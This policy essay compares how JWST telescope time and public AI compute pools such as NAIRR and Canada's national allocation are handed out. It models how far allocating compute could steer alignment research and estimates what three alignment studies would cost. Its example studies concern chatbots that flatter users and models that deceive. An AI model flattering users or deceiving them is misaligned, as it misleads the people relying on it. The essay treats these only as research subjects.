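# Why compute is harder than telescope time to use as a lever on alignment research

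## How telescope time and public compute are handed out

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It needs compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study AI models. Compute is expensive, and some people propose to steer alignment research by deciding who gets it. Their precedent is telescope time in astronomy. Scientists want far more time on the largest telescopes than is available, so observatories convene allocation committees to rank applications and recommend who gets time. The United States and Canada now take applications in a broadly similar way for their public pools, the compute that governments or charities pay for and hand out.

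The usual measure of scarcity in such competitions is oversubscription, the amount requested divided by the amount available. If astronomers request 5,000 hours on a telescope with 1,000 hours available, the oversubscription is five to one.

### One cycle of the James Webb Space Telescope

NASA built the James Webb Space Telescope with the European and Canadian space agencies, and the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore manages its scientific programme in yearly cycles. STScI opened the fifth cycle on 1 August 2025 with its *JWST Call for Proposals for Cycle 5*. Universities, companies and other organisations, American or foreign, could apply for part of a total of up to 8,000 hours. That total cannot go much higher, because a year has only 8,760 hours and the telescope can store a limited amount of data between its two daily radio contacts with Earth, as STScI explained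 in *Schedule for Cycle 1 Science Operations Released*.

Proposals for JWST Cycle 5 were due on 15 October, with later deadlines for scientists kept from working by a US government shutdown. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, count 2,930 submissions, a record for any major observatory. STScI disqualified 75 for breaking rules on length, format, policy or anonymity, which left 2,855. Of these, 2,568 were General Observer proposals for new observations, which together requested 99,782 hours. Another 231 proposed theory or work on archived data.

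In the dual-anonymous review, reviewers do not learn who wrote a proposal, and applicants do not learn who graded it. A proposal may not name its team, describe the team's expertise, claim earlier publications as the team's own, or mention that the project is a student's thesis. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz say the purpose is to move attention from the people to the science. Applicants must also declare any use of generative AI. Submitting many proposals does not seem to help, since the lead scientists who submitted the most in Cycle 5 had none accepted, though Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz call this anecdotal.

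The size of a request determines who reads it. Requests for 20 hours or fewer went to 322 outside reviewers in eight panels, who graded without meeting. Requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels with 191 members, who graded alone, then met online for four days in February 2026 to discuss and regrade the top 30 to 35%. Requests for more than 130 hours went to two executive committees, one for our galaxy and one for everything beyond it, which met in person at the institute. The discussion panels sent the committees comments on some of these large proposals.

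Each panel starts with N hours, a number proportional to the hours requested in the proposals it receives, and carefully ranks its best proposals until their requests total 2N hours. The split of time between fields therefore largely follows demand. STScI (2026) reported that the spread of topics in the final selection matched the spread in the submissions, though this doesn't show whether committees change what astronomers study. If two proposals would produce nearly the same science, a panel may reject the second as a waste of telescope time. A repeat of an existing observation (same target, same instrument settings, similar exposure) needs a scientific reason.

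This process produces a recommendation, and the director of STScI makes the final allocation of both observing time and funding, according to the institute's *JWST Peer Review Guide*. The director received the Cycle 5 list on 5 March 2026, and the institute announced the results on 13 March. It selected 254 programmes, about one in eleven of those proposed, and awarded them 8,009 hours of prime time, the telescope's main observing time, which excludes what a second instrument collects alongside. Ten large programmes received a total of 1,430 hours, and 105 very small ones received 1,116.

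Staff then check each selected programme for technical problems and for duplication of earlier cycles. The teams finalise a version that the telescope can execute, and planners fit it into a Long-Range Plan, which assigns most observations a window within the next 12 to 18 months (STScI, *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb*). Schedulers build a shorter plan for each week, allowing for the capacity of the onboard data recorder and for momentum building up in the reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the telescope. According to Chen, Adler and Gardner, the flight operations team transmits the plan at the start of the week, and at the end of it the planners update their records to show which programmes the telescope carried out. *The JWST Observation Plan Executive* (Zak and Crawford, 2025) describes the onboard program that works through the plan.

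The observatory operates the telescope and delivers the data to the astronomer who won the time. Most observations succeed. STScI's *JWST Implementation of Approved Programs* reports that 3.2% of JWST observations failed in the year to June 2026 and that the telescope skipped another 1.1%. Many of the failures happened because the telescope could not lock on to its guide star.

The data go to a public archive, the Barbara A. Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes. For 2,275 of the Cycle 5 hours, or 28%, everyone gets access as soon as the data arrive. On other programmes, the team that proposed the observation can have exclusive access for a period first.

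Demand for time on JWST has grown quickly while supply has stayed about the same. In Cycle 4, astronomers requested about 78,000 hours, roughly nine times the hours available (STScI, *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*, 2024). The ratio was about twelve to one in Cycle 5. For Cycle 6, which had a deadline around October 1, 2026, STScI's *JWST Observer News* lists 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, or 18 times the 7,700 on offer. The committee is scheduled to meet in February 2027, so the successful proposals are not yet known.

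### Compute, and what an alignment experiment does with it

Researchers usually count compute in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The chips that matter most for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Eight GPUs running for three days use 576 GPU-hours.

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve by some measure. Running the model means giving it an input and computing the output. Researchers can also record the intermediate calculations and look for patterns in them. Each of these takes compute, and for a single model, training usually takes the most.

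A team might suspect that a chatbot flatters its users. Developers often train chatbots on user ratings, and users may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. To find out whether this teaches a model to endorse mistakes, the team could download a model whose weights are public and train four copies of it on different mixtures of ratings. It would then give each copy several thousand questions in which the user states a wrong answer, and count how often the copy agrees. When a copy gives the wrong answer, the team might also search its recorded calculations for signs of the correct one. If each copy needs eight GPUs for three days, training alone takes 2,304 GPU-hours. This is alignment research because the developers wanted a truthful assistant and the team is checking whether the training produced one.

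Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Another team might take the same public model, train it on programming problems with a reward whenever its code passes the tests, and measure whether it solves harder problems than before. That team would use the same chips and much of the same software to answer a different question.

Safety research is broader than alignment research. It includes any work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, such as work on preventing misuse of a model that does exactly what its users ask.

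### An application to the National AI Research Resource

The main American public pool is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads with other federal agencies and private partners. A federal task force began work on it in 2020 and recommended a pilot in 2023. An executive order from President Biden launched the pilot, which opened in January 2024. President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop that the pilot had continued. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* (2026) covers the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would establish NAIRR in law. Congress had not passed it at the time.

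The first call for applications to the NAIRR pilot emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and treated other subjects as secondary, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. A broader call opened in May 2024. *NAIRR Program*, a web page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a national laboratory's computing centre, reproduces that call. It lists research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of several focus areas, alongside cancer treatment and farming. By January 2026 safety no longer had its own entry. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), lists AI methods for scientific discovery and improvements in "AI interpretability, security and trust" together in one item. The team studying flattery would probably apply under that item.

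A team could apply for this compute if its members work in the United States for an eligible organisation. Universities, non-profits, government agencies and federally funded research centres qualify, as do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Only a few of the machines have citizenship requirements. The project must have an AI component, and the team must use up its award within twelve months.

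The application runs to less than three pages and has four parts:

- the scientific goal, with the method, earlier work, timetable and plan for publication
- an estimate of the compute, storage and other resources the project needs, with the calculation behind it
- the technical support the team expects, and any restrictions on its code or data
- the members of the team and their experience with work of this kind

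Dahan and colleagues put the most emphasis on estimating how much compute a project needs. They warn applicants against writing as if for a research grant, and tell them to "show your math". In their example, 150 students on a university course each use a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, which makes 3,000 GPU-hours. The applicant then has to convert that total into the billing units of the chosen machine, in this case 96,000. The flattery team would set out its 2,304 GPU-hours in the same way, add the cost of the questioning, and ideally support both figures with a small trial run. NAIRR offers start-up awards for such trials. They last up to three months on one machine, and applicants get a review within two weeks.

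At least two reviewers read each research application, with the number depending on its size and complexity. They consider whether the project fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon, whether the method is feasible, whether the project needs NAIRR's resources, and whether its estimate of those needs is sound. They also judge the team's knowledge and experience, which Webb's reviewers may not see.

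After a favourable review, a matching committee decides what the team gets. Every resource provider, including private companies, has a representative on the committee, which can reduce the amount or offer a different machine from the one requested. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that the companies not see their proposal. Teams can apply at any time, and reviewers consider applications about once a month. Under the 2024 call, teams that applied by the 15th were to get a decision by the end of the month. According to the 2026 slides, a decision can take up to three months, and setting up the accounts takes another one to three weeks.

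The team may get time on a federally funded supercomputer, such as DeltaAI at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has 456 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or Vista at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which has 608 of the related Grace Hopper chips. It may get credits with a commercial cloud provider. In January 2026 the available providers included Microsoft and IBM, while the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were paused. The team may also get access to models that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run on their own machines. This access would be useful for the flattery study because the team could question commercial chatbots whose weights are not public.

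The team then runs its own jobs, on a supercomputer or in the cloud, and reports back to NAIRR. According to Columbia University's guide for its own applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, the programme expects two or three paragraphs after one month, the same again after six, and a three-page report at the end. Teams must make their results public, and NAIRR lists each project leader and award on its website.

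The NAIRR pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF counts over 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a permanent NAIRR operations centre together with the Texas centre, with $35 million from NSF over five years. The award pays for organisation and services. The centre will run a single national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and move the parts of the pilot worth keeping into a lasting programme.

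### What Canada's figures show about scarcity

Canada publishes how much compute researchers asked for alongside how much they got. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs the national research computers and holds a yearly competition for time on them. More than 100 academic experts in ten subject committees score the science in each new application, and the Alliance's technical staff check that the request is reasonable and choose a suitable machine. The competition received 702 applications in 2025.

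The Alliance measures time on ordinary processors (CPUs) in core-years. A core-year is the use of one processor core for a year. GPUs vary too much in power for a simple count, so since 2024 the Alliance has weighted each model by performance and measured the total in "reference GPU unit" years, or RGU-years.

| Resource and year | Capacity | Requested | Awarded | Share of request met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
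| CPU core-years, 2024 | 232,560 | 444,810 | 189,102 | 43% |
| CPU core-years, 2025 | 700,192 | 491,353 | 416,260 | 84% |
| GPU RGU-years, 2024 | 6,164 | 23,990 | 5,022 | 21% |
| GPU RGU-years, 2025 | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% |

New machines roughly tripled both CPU and GPU capacity between the two years, which lifted CPU capacity above demand. Requests for GPUs rose by 83% in the same year, and the competition still met less than a third of them. The Alliance attributes much of the pressure to AI.

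Requests for Canadian GPUs in 2025 came to 2.3 times the capacity, but 3.2 times the amount awarded, because the competition gave out only 70% of the capacity. Any researcher with an account can also run jobs on the national systems without an award, at lower priority and with no guaranteed amount. Requests are an uncertain measure of need. The Alliance finds that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they use, which inflates the total. It also turns away requests below a minimum size (25 RGU-years for GPUs, 200 core-years for CPUs), so the figures leave out the smallest users.

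A single award can be modest. Dalhousie University's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) describes one from April 2026, which gave a group that develops AI for monitoring dairy cows and poultry 558 core-years and 10 RGU-years for about twelve months. The Alliance estimated the award's value at about 184,000 Canadian dollars. It bases such estimates on the average cost of running the national machines and cautions that they are not market prices.

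## The argument from telescopes to compute, and what it assumes

Several researchers have proposed using access to compute to steer AI research. They have different reasons, and only some draw on the example of shared scientific facilities.

### Who has proposed it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed version of the argument. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several universities and institutes. They argue that control over compute would let policymakers see who is developing advanced AI, enforce rules about it, and influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". They call this last power allocation. A policymaker who could tell which developers and projects were likely to do good would give them more compute and leave less for the rest. Sastry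 and colleagues name NAIRR, the American public compute pool, among the leading examples of allocation today.

They argue that compute suits this purpose better than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep others from using. Chips are also easy to count, large clusters are hard to hide, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making chips.

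Sastry and colleagues suggest that allocating compute could help risk-reducing technologies arrive before the technologies that create the risks, an idea known as differential technological development. Allocation could also change the speed of AI progress as a whole. For this they describe a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices, then resell them or rent them out at a pace they choose. This would give an allocator close to the control an observatory has over supply. They compare the reserve to oil reserves and central banks, and they list serious drawbacks: it would concentrate power, probably raise the price of compute, and tie up public money in chips that lose value. They also say they disagree among themselves about which of these ideas are desirable at all.

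The same chapter discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. This would be an international project with its own large computing cluster. One variant, a "CERN for AI Safety", would concentrate on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour. Here Sastry and colleagues do cite scientific facilities: CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. They focus on how countries, including rivals, shared the cost of equipment too expensive for a university or even some governments.

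GovAI researchers had earlier asked governments to attach conditions to public compute. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, advised the task force designing NAIRR. They wrote that because compute is "a finite, rivalrous resource", NAIRR would have to make difficult decisions about who gets it. They wanted those decisions to depend partly on whether researchers foresee and prevent risks from their models, and larger requests to face more review. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, recommended the same tiered review for a British public pool. They argued that governing compute would help the UK "steer global development of this technology in line with its values". Both proposals drew on practices outside science. Heim and Anderljung based their tiers on rules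 for access to sensitive data, and Whittlestone and colleagues compared checks on large users of compute to the checks banks make on their customers.

*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips, and give academics and non-profits access to them for research on AI safety and other subjects of public benefit. The charity would also slow down the leading AI companies by using up part of the chip supply that limits them. A commenter asked why researchers should prefer this to money, which they could spend with any cloud provider or on something other than compute. The post's author conceded that running a data centre probably made no sense, but explained that the original reason for it was to compete for chips with the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. A charity that rents from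 the cloud may only displace other cloud customers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to allocating compute in general, since many economists think it is better to give people cash than goods.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a post about how AI safety might become a large coordinated science, distinguishes projects that a government directs towards a narrow goal, such as the Manhattan Project, from projects that scientists start because they need to pool resources, such as telescopes and CERN. The author prefers the second kind for AI safety because a shared facility could support many approaches at once, and a goal set from above might be wrong. So in the proposal closest to the telescope precedent, the author values telescopes for the variety of research they allow and has little interest in the committee that allocates observing time.

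### The five premises

Put together, the argument from telescope committees to compute runs roughly as follows:

1. By choosing who gets a scarce resource, an allocation committee shifts what a field studies.
2. The committee controls the only supply, so a team that it refuses cannot do the work.
3. Teams use the resource as the committee approved.
4. The work serves only its stated aim.
5. The committee's pool is a large part of what the whole field uses.

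If all five assumptions hold for compute, a committee that hands it out can shift AI research towards safety, or alignment research towards the topics the committee thinks most useful.

All the premises except the first seem to hold for the James Webb Space Telescope. An astronomer whose proposal is rejected cannot rent an equivalent telescope. The observatory carries out the approved observation itself, so the winning team cannot point the telescope at something else. A spectrum of a distant galaxy does not help a rival project that the committee hoped to hold back. The committee's 8,000 hours are nearly all of the telescope's time.

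Each of these premises is doubtful for compute. Cloud companies sell it to anyone who can pay, and NAIRR's users run their own jobs. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The frontier labs own far more chips than any public pool. Each premise can still be partly true, so the important question is how much power the committee keeps.

The argument also makes two assumptions that the list leaves out. One is that the committee can recognise good work in advance. Sastry and colleagues call allocation "a blunt tool" partly because it needs reliable information, before any work begins, about which projects will help and which will do harm. The other is that a shortage of compute is what holds the research back. Sastry and colleagues note that extra compute achieves little without people who know how to use it. Some studies also need so little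 compute that a committee could not stop them by refusing them chips. Heim and Anderljung estimated that one investigation of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, probably used less than $100 of compute.

### Whether telescope committees change what astronomers study

The committee that allocates time on the Webb telescope turns down more than nine of every ten hours astronomers request, so it has a lot of power over which observations happen, but it seems to have much less effect on the balance between subjects.

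According to Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, the most distant galaxies received 27% of the observing time in Cycle 5, stars 15%, the atmospheres of exoplanets (planets that orbit other stars) 14%, and the formation of planetary systems 13%. Four other categories shared the rest. STScI reported that this division of time matched the proposals, and it had said the same of Cycle 4 in *STScI Announces The JWST Cycle 4 General Observer Program*, republished by Cowing (2025).

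The proportional rule for dividing hours between panels makes this outcome likely. If astronomers request R hours in total and T are available, a panel with requests for r hours gets T × r/R, so it can accept a fraction T/R of what its applicants want. That fraction is the same for every panel, and in Cycle 5 it was about 8%. If exoplanet researchers doubled their requests while the total stayed the same, the exoplanet panels would have twice as many hours to give. (This simplifies a little, because large, medium and small requests draw on separate allowances.)

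The grading does not favour any subject either. STScI's *JWST Proposal Selection Procedures* tells reviewers to weigh three criteria equally: a proposal's importance within its immediate subfield, its importance beyond it, and whether Webb is suitable and the plan is feasible. The second criterion may help topics that interest many astronomers, but only against other proposals in the same panel. STScI also redrew the categories for Cycle 4 to fit the topics that Webb's users work on, according to a summary on the astronomy site EURECA.

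A panel has more room to choose which topics get time within a category. A panel on exoplanet atmospheres could fill its hours with giant planets or with small rocky ones, and the published shares would look the same. The instruction to consider scientific balance in the final ranking probably limits this, but we can't tell by how much from figures for broad categories.

When STScI wants more of a certain kind of observation, it usually acts before the committee meets. For Cycle 5 it introduced two special initiatives to invite such proposals. The Long-Term Monitoring Initiative is for observations that track change over time or give later astronomers a baseline for doing so. The Roman Preparatory Science Initiative is for observations that would add to the work of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, a NASA observatory for wide surveys of the sky.

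STScI's *HST Special Initiatives* traces the Hubble Space Telescope's monitoring initiative to the Astro2020 Decadal Survey, in which American astronomers set priorities for the coming ten years. The survey had emphasised objects that change over time, so STScI asked a working group how Hubble could contribute, and created the initiative in response. A later version of the page adds that the review committee must judge the scientific value of the whole programme, which can run over several cycles, and not just the first year's observations. The survey, the working group and STScI had therefore all influenced the proposals before reviewers read them.

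The results appear in STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) and, for Hubble, in STScI's *H33 TAC Results Public*.

| Call | Proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb Cycle 5, all proposals | 2,855 | 254 | 9% |
| Webb Cycle 5, Long-Term Monitoring | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| Webb Cycle 5, Roman Preparatory Science | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Hubble Cycle 33, Long-Term Monitoring | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| Hubble Cycle 33, Roman Preparatory Science | 21 | 6 | 29% |

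On Webb, monitoring proposals succeeded at about the same rate as others. Proposals linked to Roman succeeded at twice that rate, but there were only six successes, so the difference could be due to luck or unusually good proposals. Half of Hubble's monitoring proposals succeeded in a cycle when only 12 of its 98 medium-sized proposals did, which looks more like real encouragement. The two initiatives together received only about 330 of Webb's 8,009 hours, or 4%, after adjusting for one programme that counts under both.

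An initiative can encourage astronomers to use a capability of the telescope rather than study a particular subject. Hubble also has one for ultraviolet observations, which lets them choose what to study. STScI's *UV Initiative* reports that the accepted programmes span almost every category of astronomy.

The director of STScI can steer more directly, by committing time from a reserve called Director's Discretionary Time. In July 2024 the director, Jennifer Lotz, committed about 500 hours of Webb time and 250 orbits of Hubble time to a search for atmospheres on rocky planets around M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars (STScI (2024)). A working group had recommended the search after gathering astronomers' views, and a team at the institute runs it as the Rocky Worlds programme. Webb measures the infrared light from each planetary system as the planet passes behind its star, while Hubble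 records the stars' ultraviolet light. STScI places the programme in a tradition that includes the Hubble Deep Field, a famous long exposure of a small patch of sky. The observations will probably continue until early 2027, and astronomers everywhere get the data quickly.

Five hundred hours is about 6% of one year's general observing on Webb, and the programme takes more than two years to use it. This is a lot for one question about one kind of planet, since the ten large programmes the committee chose in Cycle 5 averaged 143 hours each.

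A committee could also influence a field without rejecting anyone, if astronomers changed their plans to match what they thought it wanted. The rule for dividing hours gives them little reason to switch categories, because the chance of success is about the same in each. The special initiatives do give them a reason to change their plans, and some responded. STScI's *Another Record Proposal Submission from JWST Observers* reports that the 2,935 proposals initially received for Cycle 5 included 52 for long-term monitoring and 35 for Roman, together about 3%. Yet the distribution across scientific categories was similar to previous cycles, according to the same announcement.

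It is hard to tell how many of these astronomers changed topic. Someone who already planned to follow the weather on Neptune could submit the same proposal under the new heading. The leaders of Rocky Worlds also encouraged astronomers to propose observations that would complement theirs, but the invitation doesn't show that anyone changed topic. Comparing the same people's proposals before and after a new initiative would give better evidence, but there seems to be no published study that does this.

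The larger decisions about what astronomers and physicists study may come earlier still, when governments choose which facilities to build. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in the 1990s. The post credits the cancellation to testimony from prominent physicists in another field, who said the project would take money from their work, although its rising cost was also a major reason. The cancellation affected particle physics more than any allocation of time on an existing machine could have.

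So the first premise is true of individual projects, but of whole subjects mainly where someone has set time aside in advance. A compute committee that copied Webb's ordinary procedure would give safety research a share in proportion to the requests from safety researchers. To give it more, the pool's managers would have to reserve a share for safety before applications arrived. NAIRR's first call, with its emphasis on safe and trustworthy AI, came close to this.

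### Moving compute from capability research to safety research

People who want to steer AI research through compute may want to move compute from capability research to safety research, or to choose among topics within alignment research. The first aim has no real counterpart on Webb, because although exoplanet researchers compete with galaxy researchers for hours, nobody thinks studying galaxies is dangerous.

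A simple calculation shows how much of the first aim can still be achieved when the premises are only partly true. The calculation does not come from any of the works above, and the numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose a pool contains P units of compute, and its managers move a share d of the pool from capability projects to safety projects. The result depends on four quantities:

- **Additionality (a)** is the share of the compute granted to safety projects that they would not otherwise have obtained.
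- **Use as approved (u)** is the share of the granted compute that teams spend on the approved project. The rest is diversion.
- **Capability spillover (k)** is the capability progress that a unit of safety compute produces, as a fraction of what a unit of capability compute produces.
- **Outside purchase (m)** is the share of the compute refused to capability projects that they then obtain elsewhere.

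The safety projects receive P·d units. Only a share a of this is new to them, and they spend a share u of that as approved:

Safety compute added = P·d·a·u

Capability research changes in three ways. The refused projects lose P·d units and replace a share m, so their loss is P·d·(1 − m). The added safety compute produces some capability progress as a side effect, equivalent to P·d·a·u·k units of capability compute. Finally, some of the new compute is diverted, P·d·a·(1 − u) units, and the accounting makes the pessimistic assumption that all of it goes into capability research. Together:

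Change in effective capability compute = P·d·[a·u·k + a·(1 − u) − (1 − m)]

"Effective" here means that the total includes progress made as a side effect, converted into the capability compute that would have produced it.

Suppose half of a pool of 100 units moves from capability research to safety research, so that P = 100 and d = 0.5. If compute worked like time on Webb, safety projects would have no other source of it, would use all of it as approved and would produce no capability progress. The refused capability projects would find no compute elsewhere. Safety research would therefore gain 50 units and capability research would lose 50.

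Now suppose that a = 0.6, u = 0.9, k = 0.3 and m = 0.8. Of the 50 units, 30 are new to the safety projects, which use 27 as approved and divert 3. The 27 units of safety research bring as much capability progress as 8.1 units of capability compute. The refused projects replace 40 of their 50 units and lose 10. Capability research therefore gains 8.1 + 3 − 10 = 1.1 units.

The table shows both cases, and then what happens when one input at a time in the second case takes its telescope-like value.

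| Case | a | u | k | m | Safety compute | Effective capability compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope-like | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +50 | −50 |
| Invented compute case | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +27 | +1.1 |
| No outside purchase | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | +27 | −38.9 |
| No capability spillover | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | +27 | −7 |
| No diversion | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +30 | −1 |
| Full additionality | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +45 | +8.5 |

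In the invented case, safety research gains a little over half of what it would have gained under the telescope model, and capability research does not shrink at all. Someone who mainly wants more safety research might still be pleased with 27 extra units at the price of 1.1, but the result does nothing for someone who wants to slow the development of more capable systems.

Outside purchase is the input that most affects capability research. With the other three inputs as they are, moving the compute reduces capability research only if the refused projects replace less than about 78% of their lost compute with outside purchases. Outside purchase doesn't affect the gain for safety research, which depends only on additionality and use as approved.

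Higher additionality increases both safety and capability research, because some of the new compute produces spillover and some is diverted. Giving a pool's compute to safety teams with no other source will therefore do the most for safety research, but it won't do more to slow capability research.

The gain of 1.1 units is a small difference between larger numbers, and it would become a loss of one unit if teams diverted nothing, so it should not be read as a prediction.

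The accounting also assumes that when a refused team buys chip time elsewhere, no other buyer goes without. If the supply of chips is fixed for the moment, the purchase may leave less for some other capability project, which would make m lower for the world as a whole than for the refused teams. *Just Compute* relies on this kind of effect when it proposes to slow the frontier labs by buying chips. The effect should weaken over time, since strong demand encourages manufacturers to expand. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that their compute reserve would maintain the incentive to build new chip factories, because governments would pay market prices.

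### Choosing among alignment topics

The second aim is closer to what a telescope panel does. A pool for alignment research might have to choose between studies of chatbots that flatter their users and attempts to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. Its managers would be glad to see either succeed. If a team they refused found compute elsewhere, the managers would have less influence over the mix of topics, but the team's work would do no harm.

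The same accounting applies, but it is simpler if teams in the two topics have similar access to other compute. The share that a refused team can replace then equals the share that a successful team would have found anyway, which is 1 − a, or 40% in the invented case. Moving 50 units from one topic to the other adds 27 units of approved work to the favoured topic, as before. The other topic loses 50 units and replaces 20. It would have spent 90% of the missing 30 on approved work, so it loses 27 units of that work. Each topic's research changes by P·d·a·u, a little over half of the change that a telescope-like pool would produce. Capability spillover matters only if one topic produces more of it than the other.

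Under these assumptions, a committee that could not slow capability research would still have considerable influence over which alignment projects go ahead. It would also need better judgement, because reviewers can often tell whether a project is about safety, but ranking alignment topics means predicting which approach will work, in a field that *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes as having competing agendas and no agreed statement of its central problem. Webb's procedure avoids most of this difficulty by basing each subject's share of time on the requests received. A committee allocating compute for alignment could do the same, but it would then give up most of its power to choose among topics.

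## Researchers can buy compute elsewhere

When Webb's committee refuses a proposal, the astronomer usually cannot get the same observation elsewhere. The second premise of the argument is this sole supply, which means that people the supplier refuses cannot get the resource from anyone else. Scarcity means only that people want more of a resource than there is, and oversubscription measures how much more. Flats in a crowded city are scarce, but a tenant whom one landlord refuses can try another.

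Many companies rent out compute. In October 2026 one sample of advertised prices for renting an Nvidia H100 covered 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for compute, says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Reference prices are useful only where there are many buyers and sellers, and on 1 December S&P Global Energy, which has published them for North American electricity and natural gas since the 1990s, announced daily prices for four models of rented GPU.

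### How a market weakens a committee

Suppose a public pool refuses a start-up that wanted 10,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model. If the start-up rents 8,000 GPU-hours from a cloud company instead, the refusal reduces its compute by only a fifth, so outside purchase (m) is 0.8.

An award may also replace compute that a group would have bought anyway. For example, an alignment group might win 10,000 GPU-hours after budgeting grant money for 4,000. Only 6,000 hours are new to it, so additionality (a) is 0.6. For the other 4,000 hours, the award works like a gift of cash. The group may use the money it saves to hire a research assistant, and the committee has no say in that choice.

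Reviewers can direct more compute to work that would not otherwise happen by favouring applicants who have no other source. NAIRR's reviewers consider need, but they also look for readiness and experience, and the teams that do best on those two criteria will often have equipment and grants already.

Nobody seems to have measured either share for a public pool. They are probably related, because the same cloud companies serve both kinds of applicant. Suppose safety projects and capability projects could each replace the same share r of their compute by buying it. Then a = 1 − r and m = r, and the earlier accounting simplifies to:

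Safety compute added = P·d·(1 − r)·u

Change in effective capability compute = −P·d·(1 − r)·u·(1 − k)

The second line is negative whenever capability spillover (k) is below 1. With the same invented values as before (half of a pool of 100 units moved to safety, u = 0.9 and k = 0.3), safety research gains 27 units and capability research loses 18.9 if r is 0.4. If r is 0.8, safety research gains 9 units and capability research loses 6.3.

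So a market that serves both groups equally well reduces the committee's influence without reversing it. In the earlier example, capability research ended up 1.1 units ahead, counting both diverted compute and spillover, because the refused capability projects could replace 80% of their compute and the safety projects only 40%. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the difference in spending power between the two groups. That difference may be large when the pool refuses a start-up with investors, but it is probably small between an alignment group and a capabilities group in the same university department.

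### What three alignment projects would cost

In October 2026 most buyers could expect to pay roughly three to six dollars an hour to rent an H100. EconoTimes reports two measures from the middle of that month. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, was $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price for on-demand use, where the customer pays by the hour with no commitment, was $3.53. The two measures draw on different data, so a buyer could not necessarily negotiate the advertised price down to the index price.

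Amazon charged more for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance: $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Prices across all the providers it compares ran from $1.49 to $6.98.

These prices are enough to estimate the cost of three projects of very different sizes. The first and third are hypothetical, and the second is the flattery study described earlier.

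The first is a small interpretability study, which tries to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. A researcher downloads a model with public weights, gives it several thousand questions, and records the intermediate calculations. She then trains a simple classifier on the recordings to test whether they contain the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. One GPU for 200 hours would probably be enough, including failed attempts.

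The flattery study fine-tunes a public model, which means training an existing model further on new data. Its four copies need 2,304 GPU-hours.

In the third project, a team trains two models from scratch, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection without any stories or papers about AI systems that deceive people. The team wants to know whether the second model deceives less. Each model has 7 billion weights and is trained on a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

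By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. For one of these models that is 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10²² operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual training precision, and a well-run job might achieve 40% of that. Each model would then take about 29,000 GPU-hours, and the pair about 58,300.

| Project | H100-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $5.97 |
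|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small interpretability study | 200 | $550 | $710 | $1,190 |
| Fine-tuning study (flattery) | 2,304 | $6,300 | $8,100 | $13,800 |
| Two models trained from scratch | 58,300 | $160,000 | $206,000 | $348,000 |

The figures leave out storage and salaries, and researchers often have to repeat runs, so a cautious team might double them.

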